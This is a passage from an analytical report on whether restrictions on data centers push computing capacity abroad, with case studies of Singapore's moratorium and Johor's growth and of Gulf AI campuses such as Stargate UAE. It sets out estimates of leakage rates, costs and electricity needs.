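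The company could also lose the site altogether, a risk that is no longer hypothetical in the Gulf since Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026. The building and equipment in the example cost about $39 billion, so an extra 0.8% chance of losing them each year would cancel out the saving on electricity, at least while the equipment is new. Insurance might cover part of the loss, but the company would have to pay for it.

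A company that moves to Malaysia to escape local opposition may meet it again there. Bangkokbiznews' *ดาต้าเซ็นเตอร์บูมสุดขีด แต่ชุมชนมาเลเซีย ‘เริ่มไม่เอาด้วย’* (2026) reports that Malaysian communities have begun to ask whether data center investment is worth the water and electricity it takes. Similar complaints led to many of the American moratoria.

### A model of the cheapest sites worldwide

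Qu and colleagues, at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Tianjin University, have made the most detailed attempt to work out where data centers would go if companies chose sites only for their power, water, fiber and land. Because data is much easier to move across continents than electricity, they ask how many delayed projects could start by 2030 if companies built near available energy and sent the work there over fiber.

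They begin with 12,445 existing clusters of data centers and project demand to 2030 under four scenarios from the International Energy Agency. In "Headwinds", AI grows slowly and investment is weak. In "High Efficiency", demand for digital services is the same as in the central "Base" case, but meeting it takes less energy. "Lift-Off" has the fastest growth. Combining the four scenarios with nine climate-policy pathways gives 36 cases.

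Next they estimate construction costs in more than 4,000 regions, adjusting for the local grid, climate, water, fiber connections and land. Their estimates for regions containing 51 established markets differ from published costs by 11.5% overall. In the model, a data center can draw power from the grid or from its own plant, and its financing can be local or come from international investors.

An optimization then chooses the sites. It minimizes:

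Z = C + λU

C is the annual cost of building and running the data centers, U is the capacity still unconnected in 2030, and λ is the penalty for each unit of U. The solution has to balance power supply and demand every hour, respect the limits of existing and planned transmission lines, stay within local water and land budgets, and let the data centers answer time-sensitive requests within 100 milliseconds.

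If developers only expand energy supplies near their existing hubs, between 10% and 15% of the world's data center capacity is still waiting for a connection in 2030. If they can build elsewhere, more than 95% of that delayed capacity comes online. In the Headwinds scenario, the average construction cost, excluding servers and chips, falls by 45.8%, from $17.7 to $9.6 per watt. In the Lift-Off scenario, where there is more competition for good sites, it falls by 43.7%. Relocation also avoids the need for 34 to 67 GW of new transmission capacity and cuts carbon emissions from the new data centers by 38%, although emissions rise in the Middle East and North Africa.

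The fall of $8.1 per watt is much larger than any gap between the US and the Gulf in Turner & Townsend's index, because the $17.7 per watt is the cost of staying at home and building a power plant for the data center, including the plant's land. Much of the saving comes from not needing that plant, so a company that can get a grid connection at home would save much less by leaving.

Canada gains the most as a host, with its hydropower, cold climate and cheap land. It receives 46.7% of relocated capacity in the Headwinds scenario, and Norway is next among the hosts the paper quantifies, with 17.8%. In the Lift-Off scenario, Canada's share falls to 29.3% because its good sites fill up. When the Nordic countries fill up too, much of the capacity leaving Europe goes to the Middle East. Nearly 90% of all relocated capacity comes from the US and Europe.

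This pattern is the cheapest, but it is a poor forecast of what companies will do. The model places every new data center in the world as a single planner would, and the penalty λ makes it connect nearly everything it can. It has no export controls or limit on chip supply, so a site in Saudi Arabia gets chips as easily as one in Quebec. It also leaves out war, and it includes political risk only as a country risk premium on the cost of capital, excluding places where that cost exceeds the expected return. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't account for energy security or data security.

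For the same reasons, the 95% is not a leakage rate. The projects in the model are delayed by the grid rather than by a government ban, and some of them would get a connection at home after 2030. The figure does suggest that physical conditions would allow L to be high by 2030 if companies had several years to plan and governments did not restrict where the chips could go.

Forecasts of what companies will build are quite different from the cheapest pattern, at least for the Gulf. S&P expects the US and Canada to take 70% of new capacity over the next four years. It expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to add 2 to 3 GW between them by 2030, less than 2% of the world total, though it says very large projects could raise this. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used language models to extract siting plans from company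 reports, policy documents and news coverage up to 2025. They project that North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific will host over 90% of the leading firms' AI computing. Canada and Norway fall inside those regions, so the projection contradicts the cheapest pattern less than it seems to. But the plans predate the moratoria of 2026 and would not show how companies reacted to them.

### Which work can run far away

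The 100-millisecond limit helps explain why American capacity in the model goes to Canada and not the Gulf. Qu and colleagues assume that a round trip through fiber takes 0.01 milliseconds per kilometer, that cables run 20% longer than the straight line, and that processing takes 5 milliseconds. The greatest distance a time-sensitive request can travel is then:

(100 − 5) ÷ (0.01 × 1.2) ≈ 7,900 km

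London is about 5,500 km from Abu Dhabi, so the Gulf can serve Europe within the limit, but Washington is too far away at more than 11,000 km. Malaysia is out of range of both the US and Western Europe. In the model, the limit doesn't apply to a quarter of AI work, while 5% of all computing must stay local because it controls robots or other equipment that can't tolerate delay.

A limit of 100 milliseconds is stricter than many chatbots need. Luo and Yang set separate limits for four kinds of inference in their simulation. The table shows how much of each kind their routing policy sent to distant sites with cheap or clean power in a run where they loosened the limits by half.

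| Type of work | Time allowed | Sent to distant energy sites |
|---|---|---|
| Live chat and coding assistants | 0.1–0.3 seconds | Almost none |
| Ordinary online questions | 0.5–1.5 seconds | 13.2% |
| Background agents | 5–60 seconds | 68.7% |
| Batch jobs, such as summarizing an archive | Minutes to hours | 79.1% |

Delay depends on the number of exchanges as well as the distance. A request may go back and forth several times between the server that handles the user's connection and the chips that run the model, for example when the model looks something up. Each exchange between Virginia and Abu Dhabi adds a round trip of about 136 milliseconds, so two use up most of even the longest time allowed for live chat. An AI agent that makes ten exchanges in the background adds about 1.4 seconds, which users are unlikely to notice.

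Moving inference to another region can cost too much to be worthwhile, even when the results would arrive in time. A conversation's context has to be copied or recomputed, and cloud companies charge for moving data between regions. In the simulation, a policy based only on electricity prices moves 51% of inference energy out of its local region. A policy that also accounts for emissions, delay and these moving costs moves 38%, or 29% if the moving costs are high. The second policy cuts electricity costs by only 8% to 10%. The busiest route in the simulation is within the US, from Virginia to Oregon.

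These stylized results cover requests moving between existing data centers, but a company choosing a new site can plan around the work it expects to run there. Training can already run abroad, and more inference should be able to as background agents account for more of it.

### What data-residency law keeps at home

Data-residency laws require companies to store or process certain data inside a country, no matter how fast the connection abroad is. Luo and Yang left legal limits out of their simulation, so their results overstate how much regulated work could move.

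These laws apply to data rather than computing, so they affect some AI work much more than others. A company can usually train a model on public web text in any country that has the chips. Work that involves running the model on hospital records or bank accounts is harder to move. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets companies send personal data abroad, but if the European Commission hasn't recognized the destination country's protections as adequate, the company needs another legal basis, usually standard contract terms. The rules for government work are often stricter. American defense contracts, for instance, generally require cloud providers to keep government data in the United States.

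S&P notes that data protection, cloud and cybersecurity rules in the UAE and Saudi Arabia also require local storage, and it expects this to increase demand for data centers there (Khaleej Times). A cloud company that wants Saudi banks or ministries as customers may need a Saudi site even if Virginia approves every project it proposes, so a site built for that reason is additional capacity rather than leakage.

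## Singapore's moratorium and the growth of Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. Johor, the Malaysian state across a one-kilometer causeway, had almost no data centers then and now has about as much live capacity as Singapore. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on leakage, because Singapore is so small that a developer it turned away couldn't move to another part of the country. But other things changed in the same years, and most of Johor's data centers opened after the pause ended.

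### What Singapore halted and how it reopened

Singapore approved 14 data centers on industrial state land in five years, with a total capacity of 768 MW, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). In the previous five years, it had approved 12, with a total capacity of 307 MW. The government was worried about the resources data centers used and about its climate commitments, so it stopped releasing state land for them and stopped companies from building new ones on state land they already held.

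Singapore's government told the industry about the moratorium in 2019 but did not announce it publicly. Developers worked out that there was a pause when they could no longer get permits, according to BeBeez's *The past, present, and future of Johor* (2025), a reprint of a trade magazine feature. Officials confirmed it only in late 2020, in a short statement to a newspaper.

By January 2022 the ministry had finished its review and said it would be more selective. Singapore then had about 1,000 MW of live capacity, according to the ministry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). Companies could apply for new capacity in a pilot round that closed in November 2022. In July 2023 the government awarded a total of 80 MW to Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape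 an outcome?* (2023) lists news reports of the awards. DayOne, the former international arm of GDS, broke ground on its share two years after the awards, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* (2025).

A second round opened in December 2025 and drew more than 20 proposals. In August 2026 the government provisionally awarded 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, or 200 MW in all, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). The four companies must build on Jurong Island and get at least half their power from green sources such as biomethane or low-carbon hydrogen. In 18 to 24 months, the board will consider whether to hold another round.

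The two rounds total 280 MW in the seven years since the pause began. At its earlier average pace, Singapore would have approved that much in less than two years. So in 2022 it replaced the ban with a tight limit on new capacity, and companies that wanted more than they were allocated still had to look elsewhere.

### Johor's live capacity and its pipeline

Johor's live data center capacity was much lower than the usual figure of over 1,500 MW, reported as growth from 10 MW in three years. Mah, in *Johor*, takes both figures from the research firm DC Byte and acknowledges that the larger includes sites under construction or still in early planning.

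| Date | Live (MW) | Pipeline (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | About 10 | – |
| End of 2022 | Between 10 and 94 | – |
| End of 2023 | 94 | About 1,500, all stages |
| End of 2024 | 401 | About 200 under construction; 3,200 committed or early-stage |
| End of 2025 | 897 | 315 under construction; 2,099 planned |
| Mid-2026 | 1,110 | 602 under construction; 2,486 planned |

The live figures from 2023 on and the pipeline figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, as reported by Phua (2026) in *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Hits Record 19.4GW in 2025* and Yaacob (2026) in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*. The 2021 live figure and the older pipeline figures come from DC Byte or are calculated from its counts. The 2022 entry is just the range between the 2021 and 2023 figures.

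The figures for Johor's live capacity are fairly solid. For the end of 2024, DC Byte's numbers imply 397 MW, and Cushman & Wakefield's figure is 401 MW. Knight Frank counted 504.8 MW in all of Malaysia, according to TechNode Global, and put about 80% of the country's capacity in Johor, or about 404 MW.

The pipeline figures are much less reliable. Knight Frank's mid-2026 count has the same 1,110 MW of live capacity but a pipeline of 8,542 MW, according to EdgeProp's *Johor leads Asia Pacific data centre pipeline* (2026). Cushman & Wakefield puts the pipeline at 3,088 MW. Cushman & Wakefield counts a site as planned once an operator has committed to it and announced it, and Knight Frank presumably starts counting earlier.

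Developers sometimes estimate a site's capacity from the size of the land, according to *Analysys Mason’s data-centre hype index* (Lim and Lee, 2024). Lim and Lee consider it normal for a market to announce about twice the capacity it will open in five years, because developers add phases only as tenants sign up. Johor has opened a larger share so far. Its live capacity in mid-2026 was about 70% of the live and planned capacity DC Byte had counted in early 2024, though some of that live capacity may have come from projects announced later.

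### Other explanations for the boom

Johor had 94 MW of data center capacity four years after Singapore's moratorium began, and more than nine-tenths of the capacity now live there opened in 2024 or later. Reuters therefore oversimplified when it called Johor the "overwhelming, $35 billion beneficiary" of the moratorium in *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), which Khaleej Times published.

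By then the AI boom had started, and demand for data centers was rising nearly everywhere. An Asian market could grow fast without a moratorium in a neighboring country, as Mumbai did when it added 226 MW in 2025. But a general boom doesn't explain why Johor filled up when other places didn't. At the end of 2025, 0.7% of Johor's colocation capacity (space that operators rent to other companies) was vacant, compared with 24.9% in Jakarta and 17.6% in Bangkok, according to Phua.

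Johor also has cheap land and power, and 26 times Singapore's area. It had the same advantages before 2019, when hardly anyone was building data centers there, so low costs don't explain why companies started looking outside Singapore. They can explain why companies picked Johor once they were looking, and why they stayed after Singapore reopened.

Malaysian policy fits the timing of Johor's growth better than Singapore's moratorium does. In 2022 the federal government introduced tax incentives for data centers. In August 2023 the national utility launched its Green Lane Pathway, which cut the wait for power from three or four years to as little as 12 months. Princeton Digital Group opened the first phase of a 150 MW campus in Johor 14 months after buying the land, and the state's live capacity grew rapidly the next year. Knight Frank also credited national planning guidelines, according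 to Malay Mail (2025).

The tax incentives and faster connections were available in the Klang Valley, Malaysia's established market around Kuala Lumpur, as well as in Johor. Yet by the end of 2024 Johor had about four-fifths of the country's capacity. The obvious reason is that Johor is next to Singapore, though it also has more room for very large campuses.

Chinese demand is the last rival explanation for Johor's growth. In early 2024, two operators with Chinese roots, Bridge Data Centres and GDS, ran 92% of Johor's live capacity, according to DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor*. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90% of the computing capacity in the state (*'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, 2026). Since 2022 the US has barred Chinese companies from importing its most advanced chips, and some of them reportedly rent computing in Southeast Asia instead.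 Any computing they rent in Johor for that reason is leakage from American export controls and has little to do with Singapore's moratorium.

It is unclear how much of Johor's capacity fits that description. A person familiar with DayOne told the same newspaper that TikTok accounted for less than 40% of the company's bookings and used ordinary processors there, not AI chips. The person added that four of DayOne's five largest customers were from outside Asia, including Oracle. All these sources are anonymous. An American customer also may not be the one using the machines, because Oracle and DayOne work together to serve ByteDance, according to BeBeez.

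ByteDance and GDS also provide some of the best evidence that Singapore's pause did cause leakage. Both companies evidently wanted to be in Singapore, since they applied for and won new capacity in its pilot round. At least one of them, GDS, started building in Johor while it couldn't expand in Singapore, breaking ground in April 2022, before the pilot round opened.

### How much of the growth was leakage

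The first step in estimating the leakage rate L is to work out how much capacity the pause prevented in Singapore. The government approved 768 MW in the five years to about the start of 2021, an average of 154 MW a year. Those years include the first part of the pause, and if all the approvals came before mid-2019, the pace was about 219 MW a year. No new capacity was available for four years, from mid-2019 until the awards of July 2023. At these rates, the pause prevented between 614 and 878 MW.

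If each of those data centers had opened two and a half years after its approval, the prevented capacity would have built up from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025. The next table compares that capacity with all of Johor's growth since the start of 2021, treating all of the growth as caused by the pause.

| End of year | Prevented in Singapore (MW) | Added in Johor (MW) | Highest possible L |
|---|---|---|---|
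| 2023 | 307–439 | 84 | 19–27% |
| 2024 | 461–658 | 391 | 59–85% |
| 2025 | 614–878 | 887 | 101–144% |

By the end of 2023, Johor had replaced only about a quarter of Singapore's lost capacity, even if all of Johor's growth is attributed to the moratorium. Using the headline figure of 1,500 MW in the formula for that year would have given an L of at least 340%. Johor caught up within the next two years.

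The 2025 figures overestimate L, because companies would have built some of Johor's capacity anyway. Counting only the 84 MW that opened by the end of 2023, most of which companies must have planned before the AI boom, gives an L of 10–14%. That is surely too low, since companies also started some of the later campuses during the pause.

We can get a high estimate by assuming that, without the pause, Johor would have grown only as large as Jakarta, which had 322 MW at the end of 2025. Johor's lead of 575 MW then gives an L of 65–94%. This is probably too high because it attributes the effects of Malaysia's fast power connections and Chinese demand to the pause. Attributing only half the lead to the pause gives 33–47%.

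L was between 10% and 94% by the end of 2025, and a third to a half seems the most reasonable guess. The estimate leaves out other hosts. The Klang Valley absorbed much of the overflow in the early years, according to BeBeez, and some projects went to Batam, an Indonesian island a short ferry ride from Singapore. Johor took most of the overflow that went to either Johor or Batam, according to W.Media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up*. Including the other hosts would raise L, probably more for 2023 than for 2025.

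Most of Johor's pipeline can't be projects displaced by Singapore's original pause. Singapore's entire live capacity is about 1.1 GW, and it would hardly have approved another 3 GW in a few years, let alone 8.5 GW. But the rationing that replaced the pause is still pushing projects out of Singapore. BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the credit rating agency Fitch said the 200 MW award fell well short of what companies had asked for, and that it expected much of the unmet demand to shift to Johor. If each of the 16 or more losing proposals was for 50 MW, they came to at least 800 MW, more than Johor had under construction at the time. Some of those proposals may have been speculative, and Fitch expects power, grid upgrades and equipment to limit how quickly Johor can build.

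### Johor becomes more selective

In October 2025 BeBeez described Johor as free of large-scale opposition to data centers. Four months later, residents of Iskandar Puteri protested against a 300 MW complex that the Chinese company ZDATA was building near their homes. Reuters called the protests the first of their kind in Malaysia. Residents complained about dust, lost greenery and falling water pressure. The land developer set up two free car washes, and ZDATA denied causing the water problems.

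Well before that, in April 2024, the state set up a committee of 20 state and federal agencies to check each proposal's water, power and cooling. Johor rejected up to 30% of applications in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit ‘time to power’ bottleneck*, which cites an industry guide. According to the guide, the rejections and delays resulted from late planning problems, mismatched utility timelines and confusion over who should build substations. The state government has given the same 30% figure for its committee's rejections but attributed them to sustainability and infrastructure standards.

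Late in 2025 Johor banned the two most water-intensive categories of data center, which can use as much as 50 million liters a day. The ban seems to exclude designs that few developers would have built there anyway, since the 19 data centers operating in the state have approval for only 21.3 million liters a day between them, about 1% of Johor's treated water. The limits on water for ordinary projects have probably had more effect. Those 19 data centers originally asked for 73.1 million liters a day, and the state approved less than a third of that (The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output*).

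Accounts differ on whether water shortages have driven investment away. A member of parliament asked the federal trade ministry how much investment Malaysia had lost or might lose because Johor had deferred new data centers until 2027 for lack of water. The ministry replied in February 2026 that, as of January, water shortages had not delayed any investment or put any at risk of moving to another country, according to Malay Mail (2026). Both accounts could be true if Johor was holding back new approvals while existing projects went ahead. The ministry also had good reason to reassure investors.

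Malaysia's federal government has been selective in a different way. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February that for about two years it had been turning away data centers unrelated to AI. He did not define an AI data center, and a planning consultant quoted in CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’* said that if a few GPUs were enough to qualify, every operator would claim to have an AI data center. The policy might hinder a company displaced from Singapore with ordinary cloud work, but not one displaced from the US with AI work. A host can therefore become stricter overall and remain just as open to leakage of AI work.

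Rules continued to tighten through the autumn. In October the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centers would have to pay for all the electricity they had contracted for, even if they didn't use it. He also told state governments that month to check how much water they had before promising it to developers (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). The digital ministry expects to bring a data center bill to parliament in 2027. In November a new US licensing rule for advanced chips added another obstacle, and some lenders put deals on hold.

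Late that month Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, told the state assembly that he would never sacrifice people's well-being to attract investment. In the same speech he urged the federal government to stop delaying its plan for a special economic zone with Singapore, so that Johor would not lose momentum and miss out on projects (The Straits Times' *Johor won’t sacrifice people’s well-being for data centre investments* (2026)).

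The stricter rules haven't stopped construction so far, and capacity under construction in Johor nearly doubled in the first half of 2026. But some developers may be looking further away. An analyst at the property company Savills told Reuters that he was already seeing more interest in Thailand, which had 859 MW under construction in mid-2026, compared with Malaysia's 1,039 MW. Projects could leave Johor for Thailand, as earlier ones left Singapore for Johor, and an estimate of Singapore's leakage based on Johor alone would miss them.

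### Amsterdam and Dublin

Amsterdam and a neighboring municipality stopped issuing permits for new data centers in July 2019, within months of Singapore's moratorium, and resumed about a year later with limits on power and location. In 2022 the Dutch government restricted the largest data centers nationwide but left two areas in the north open to them. In Ireland, the grid operator largely stopped offering data centers new connections around Dublin. In late 2025 the Irish energy regulator set terms for new connections that require large data centers to provide their own generation or storage.

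The capacity prevented in these cities is much harder to trace, because neither has a nearby equivalent of Johor. A developer that couldn't build in Amsterdam could try the north of the Netherlands, which wouldn't count as leakage, or choose Frankfurt, Madrid, Milan or the Nordic countries. The same EU data law applies in all of them, and fiber links are good. Those markets were already growing, so a few hundred displaced megawatts spread among them would hardly be visible. In Ireland, some developers tried to stay by generating their own power from gas. There is no sound basis for estimating L for either city, and the lack of a visible boom nearby doesn't mean that it was low.

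*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of data center projects outside the US, found reported setbacks at 30% of projects in Malaysia, 27% in Ireland and 25% in the Netherlands. These figures depend on press coverage, but they suggest that by 2025 building in Malaysia was no smoother than in two European countries known for restricting data centers.

### From cloud capacity to frontier AI

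Most of the work that Singapore displaced was ordinary cloud computing for nearby customers. Johor could take it because data crosses the causeway almost instantly and companies could keep using Singapore's undersea cables. A company displaced from Virginia would have many more possible locations for training a frontier model. Even for work that needs quick responses, distance may matter less than Johor's success suggests. When Qu and colleagues halved the maximum latency in their model, from 100 to 50 milliseconds, the share of delayed capacity left without a connection rose by only about 3%. Based on location alone, L could be higher for frontier AI than it was for Singapore.

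The capacity lost to a national halt in the US would be harder to replace because there could be much more of it. Singapore's pause prevented less than 1 GW over four years, and Johor did not replace that capacity until 2025. At the pace of its best year so far, when it added 496 MW, Johor would need about 20 years to replace the 10 GW that a US halt might prevent. Several hosts could share the work, and many now have the contractors and experience that Johor lacked in 2019, so they would probably start faster. But they would compete for the same transformers, turbines and engineers. Malaysia has a pipeline of 12.3 GW with electricity secured, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), but capacity equal to only about a twelfth of that is under construction.

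The companies that left Singapore could also buy most of the servers they needed without a foreign government's permission. Frontier developers usually can't, because their chips may need an American license.

Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, already expect US restrictions to push some data center projects abroad. They told The Business Times in November that large cloud companies affected by the restrictions could still choose Malaysia, which would soften the effect of the new chip rule on Malaysian builders. However, Kenanga covers those builders' shares and named no project that had moved. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were all building in Malaysia before the American moratoria of 2026.

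## Data center campuses in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Some of the largest AI campuses planned outside the United States are in the Gulf, but very little of that capacity is running yet. The whole Middle East has about 1 GW of live data center capacity of all kinds, with 2.2 GW under construction and another 12 GW planned, according to October 2026 figures from the property company JLL, cited by EnterpriseAM. The region has been at war since the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iranian drones have damaged several American data centers there.

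### The projects

The UAE-US AI Campus, near Abu Dhabi, is planned for up to 5 GW. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster, although officials and newspapers often use that name for the whole campus. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the project is led by G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. G42's data center unit, Khazna, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners.

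OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant and eventually take 20% of the campus, or 1 GW. But in September 2026 it still hadn't signed a lease, and the deal appeared to have stalled, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. OpenAI told Reuters that month that it was making "good progress" with the UAE on infrastructure. In November it signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, none of them a lease as described in Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026). They cover AI for the state oil company ADNOC, machine-readable government rules, investment analysis, and a five-year partnership with a G42 subsidiary.

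Microsoft plans to spend $7.9 billion in the UAE from 2026 to 2029, which would bring its total since 2023 to $15.2 billion (Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026)). These sums are hard to convert into megawatts, but they include a 200 MW data center in Abu Dhabi that Microsoft arranged in late 2025 and that was under construction in September. That month Microsoft also announced more than $10 billion of spending across the Gulf by 2030. Only $2 billion of it was new, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

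Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns. In October, Humain and Nvidia announced a program of up to 84 MW with about 27,000 GPUs. The first phase is due in the last quarter of 2026, and larger phases are due from mid-2027 (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, 2026). Of the 84 MW, 50 MW is for an American customer that Humain hasn't named (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). A year earlier, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, more than 20 times the number in the October program.

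Humain has two larger plans. One is a 500 MW data center with Elon Musk's xAI, which Musk announced in November 2025. The other is a 2025 agreement with Nvidia for up to 500 MW over five years, according to UA.News. The 84 MW may be part of that agreement, so adding all three figures could count some capacity twice. American cloud companies have their own Saudi projects. Microsoft planned to open a cloud region there in November, and Amazon plans up to 50 MW in the kingdom's first AI zone by 2028.

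Qatar started later. Its sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company called Qai, which announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield in December 2025. The partners hope to invest that amount, partly outside Qatar, and it is little help in estimating how many megawatts they will build.

The table shows where each project stood in mid-November 2026, as far as public reports show.

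| Project | Owner or operator | Intended users | Announced | Under construction | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Khazna builds it; OpenAI and Oracle operate it | OpenAI, Emirati government and business, customers in nearby countries | 1 GW, in a 5 GW campus | 1 GW; first 200 MW nearly finished | None reported |
| Microsoft in Abu Dhabi | Microsoft | Cloud and AI customers | 200 MW | 200 MW | None reported |
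| Humain and Nvidia | Humain | 50 MW for an American customer; the rest unclear | 84 MW | Unclear | None reported |
| Humain and xAI | Humain and xAI | xAI | 500 MW | Unclear | None reported |
| Qai and Brookfield | Qai and Brookfield | Unclear | $20 billion; capacity unclear | Unclear | None reported |

### The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE

The first 200 MW was probably not running by mid-November. In February the contractor ALEC told the Dubai stock market that it had put up the buildings and was installing the mechanical and electrical systems (Zawya, *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). The target was then the third quarter of 2026, a date the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala had given in December (Cabral, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). In May the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that the first chips had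 arrived and that the 200 MW would be online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026).

The 200 MW had not opened by the end of the third quarter. In early October, El Colombiano described it as almost finished and quoted an executive at a state AI company who said that work had "never stopped" during the war. Later that month, EnterpriseAM reported that Khazna now expected to deliver it in the fourth quarter. Hancock's article of November 18 still describes the campus's completion as in the future. Infobae reports that one of OpenAI's projects with the Abu Dhabi government already runs on GPUs in the UAE, but it doesn't name the data center, and the GPUs may be elsewhere in the country.

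In June, officials said that a first phase of 500 MW would open by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Nearly every other source, including the contractor, gives 200 MW. The article also misdates Trump's May 2025 visit to the UAE to 2026, so the 500 MW figure may be another mistake.

If the first 200 MW opens by the end of December, it will have taken about 19 months from the public announcement. That is close to the 22 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for the UAE, and fast for a site that was within range of Iranian missiles for much of that time. The other 800 MW will be a better test of how quickly the UAE can build at scale.

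### What $30 billion pays for

Reuters and EnterpriseAM put the cost of the 1 GW cluster at $30 billion. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, seemed to apply that figure to the whole campus in January, when he described a site "larger than Monaco" that would cost more than $30 billion. Cabral's report of the speech calls the entire 5 GW project Stargate UAE and says the estimate had risen from about $20 billion in spring 2025.

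The cost figure can plausibly refer only to the cluster, not the full 5 GW campus. At Turner & Townsend's price of $9.20 per watt for the UAE, buildings for 5 GW would cost $46 billion, excluding chips. The Wall Street Journal gives a cost of at least $50 billion per gigawatt including chips, or at least $250 billion for the full campus.

By that measure, $30 billion is low even for 1 GW. The buildings would cost about $9 billion, leaving $21 billion for equipment, so the figure may exclude some of the chips, perhaps because the tenants will pay for them. None of the reports breaks the figure down.

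### Electricity for the campuses

The table compares the Abu Dhabi campus's needs with the 173 TWh of electricity that the UAE used in 2025, a Wood Mackenzie figure:

| Part of the campus | Electricity per year at full load | Share of UAE consumption in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW | 1.8 TWh | 1% |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 8.8 TWh | 5% |
| Whole campus, 5 GW | 43.8 TWh | 25% |

These figures are for a site that draws 5 GW in total, as the Wall Street Journal describes it. If the 5 GW is for the computers alone, cooling and power losses would raise the site's total to about 30% of national consumption, based on the ratio in the earlier 1 GW example.

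The UAE's only nuclear plant, Barakah, has four reactors and supplies roughly a quarter of the country's electricity. Most of the rest comes from gas, with a growing share from solar. Homes and factories already use Barakah's output, so the UAE can't simply give it to the campus.

The UAE's new gas and solar plants, at 1 GW each, cover part of the 5 GW the campus needs. The gas plant is at Al Dhafra, the same part of Abu Dhabi as the campus. The solar plant needs 5.2 GW of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply a steady 1 GW. Supplying all 5 GW with solar and batteries would take 26 GW of panels and cost about $30 billion, as much as the reported price of the first cluster.

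The National notes that everything beyond the first phase is still only planned, and recommends that the UAE match each later phase with committed new power generation. Doing so would also limit how much displaced American demand the campus could absorb.

Saudi Arabia's confirmed projects are small by comparison. At full load, Humain's 84 MW would use about 0.7 TWh a year and the xAI site 4.4 TWh. Together that is less than 1% of the 755.9 TWh that the six Gulf states generated in 2023 (Soliman, 2025, *From Crude to Compute*). The whole Middle East pipeline in JLL's count, including the 12 GW still in planning, would be harder to supply. At full load it would use about 133 TWh a year, almost 18% of what the Gulf states generate. Some of that capacity is presumably outside the Gulf states, and much of it may never open.

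### Relocation or additional building

Most of the Gulf's AI capacity appears to be additional construction rather than relocation. The UAE and the United States announced the 5 GW campus in May 2025, ten months before the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill and fourteen months before New York's executive order. Microsoft has been spending heavily in the UAE since 2023, and Musk announced the Saudi xAI project in 2025. These projects all predate the 2026 moratoria, and there is no sign that the companies anticipated them.

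Humain's 84 MW program came after the moratoria, and its 50 MW for an American customer is the most likely example of relocation among these projects. But nobody has said who the customer is or why it chose Saudi Arabia. The 50 MW is also only about as much capacity as one of the four winners got in Singapore's latest round.

Slow American grids are an older problem than moratoriums, and a company that went to Abu Dhabi to escape a five-year queue in Virginia would also have relocated. Gulf governments took advantage of these delays. Aaron Bartnick, a technology official in the Biden White House, told the Wall Street Journal that they offered American companies "abundant capital, cheap energy and easy construction." Soliman argues that the US needs the Gulf's energy and capital to build new computing capacity. He is a fellow at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, and a director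 of an advisory firm, and a venture capital company's policy institute supported his report. Bartnick and Soliman describe what the Gulf offered, but they don't show that any particular company gave up an American site for a Gulf one.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the cluster as part of a program to help foreign governments build their own AI capacity in coordination with Washington, and doesn't mention American queues or permits. It also says that the UAE will invest in OpenAI's American data centers. If that money pays for sites that OpenAI couldn't otherwise afford, the deal increases construction in the US. Some Gulf companies are also building in the US directly. Core42, the cloud arm of G42, is expanding a site in New York State from 18 MW to 60 MW.

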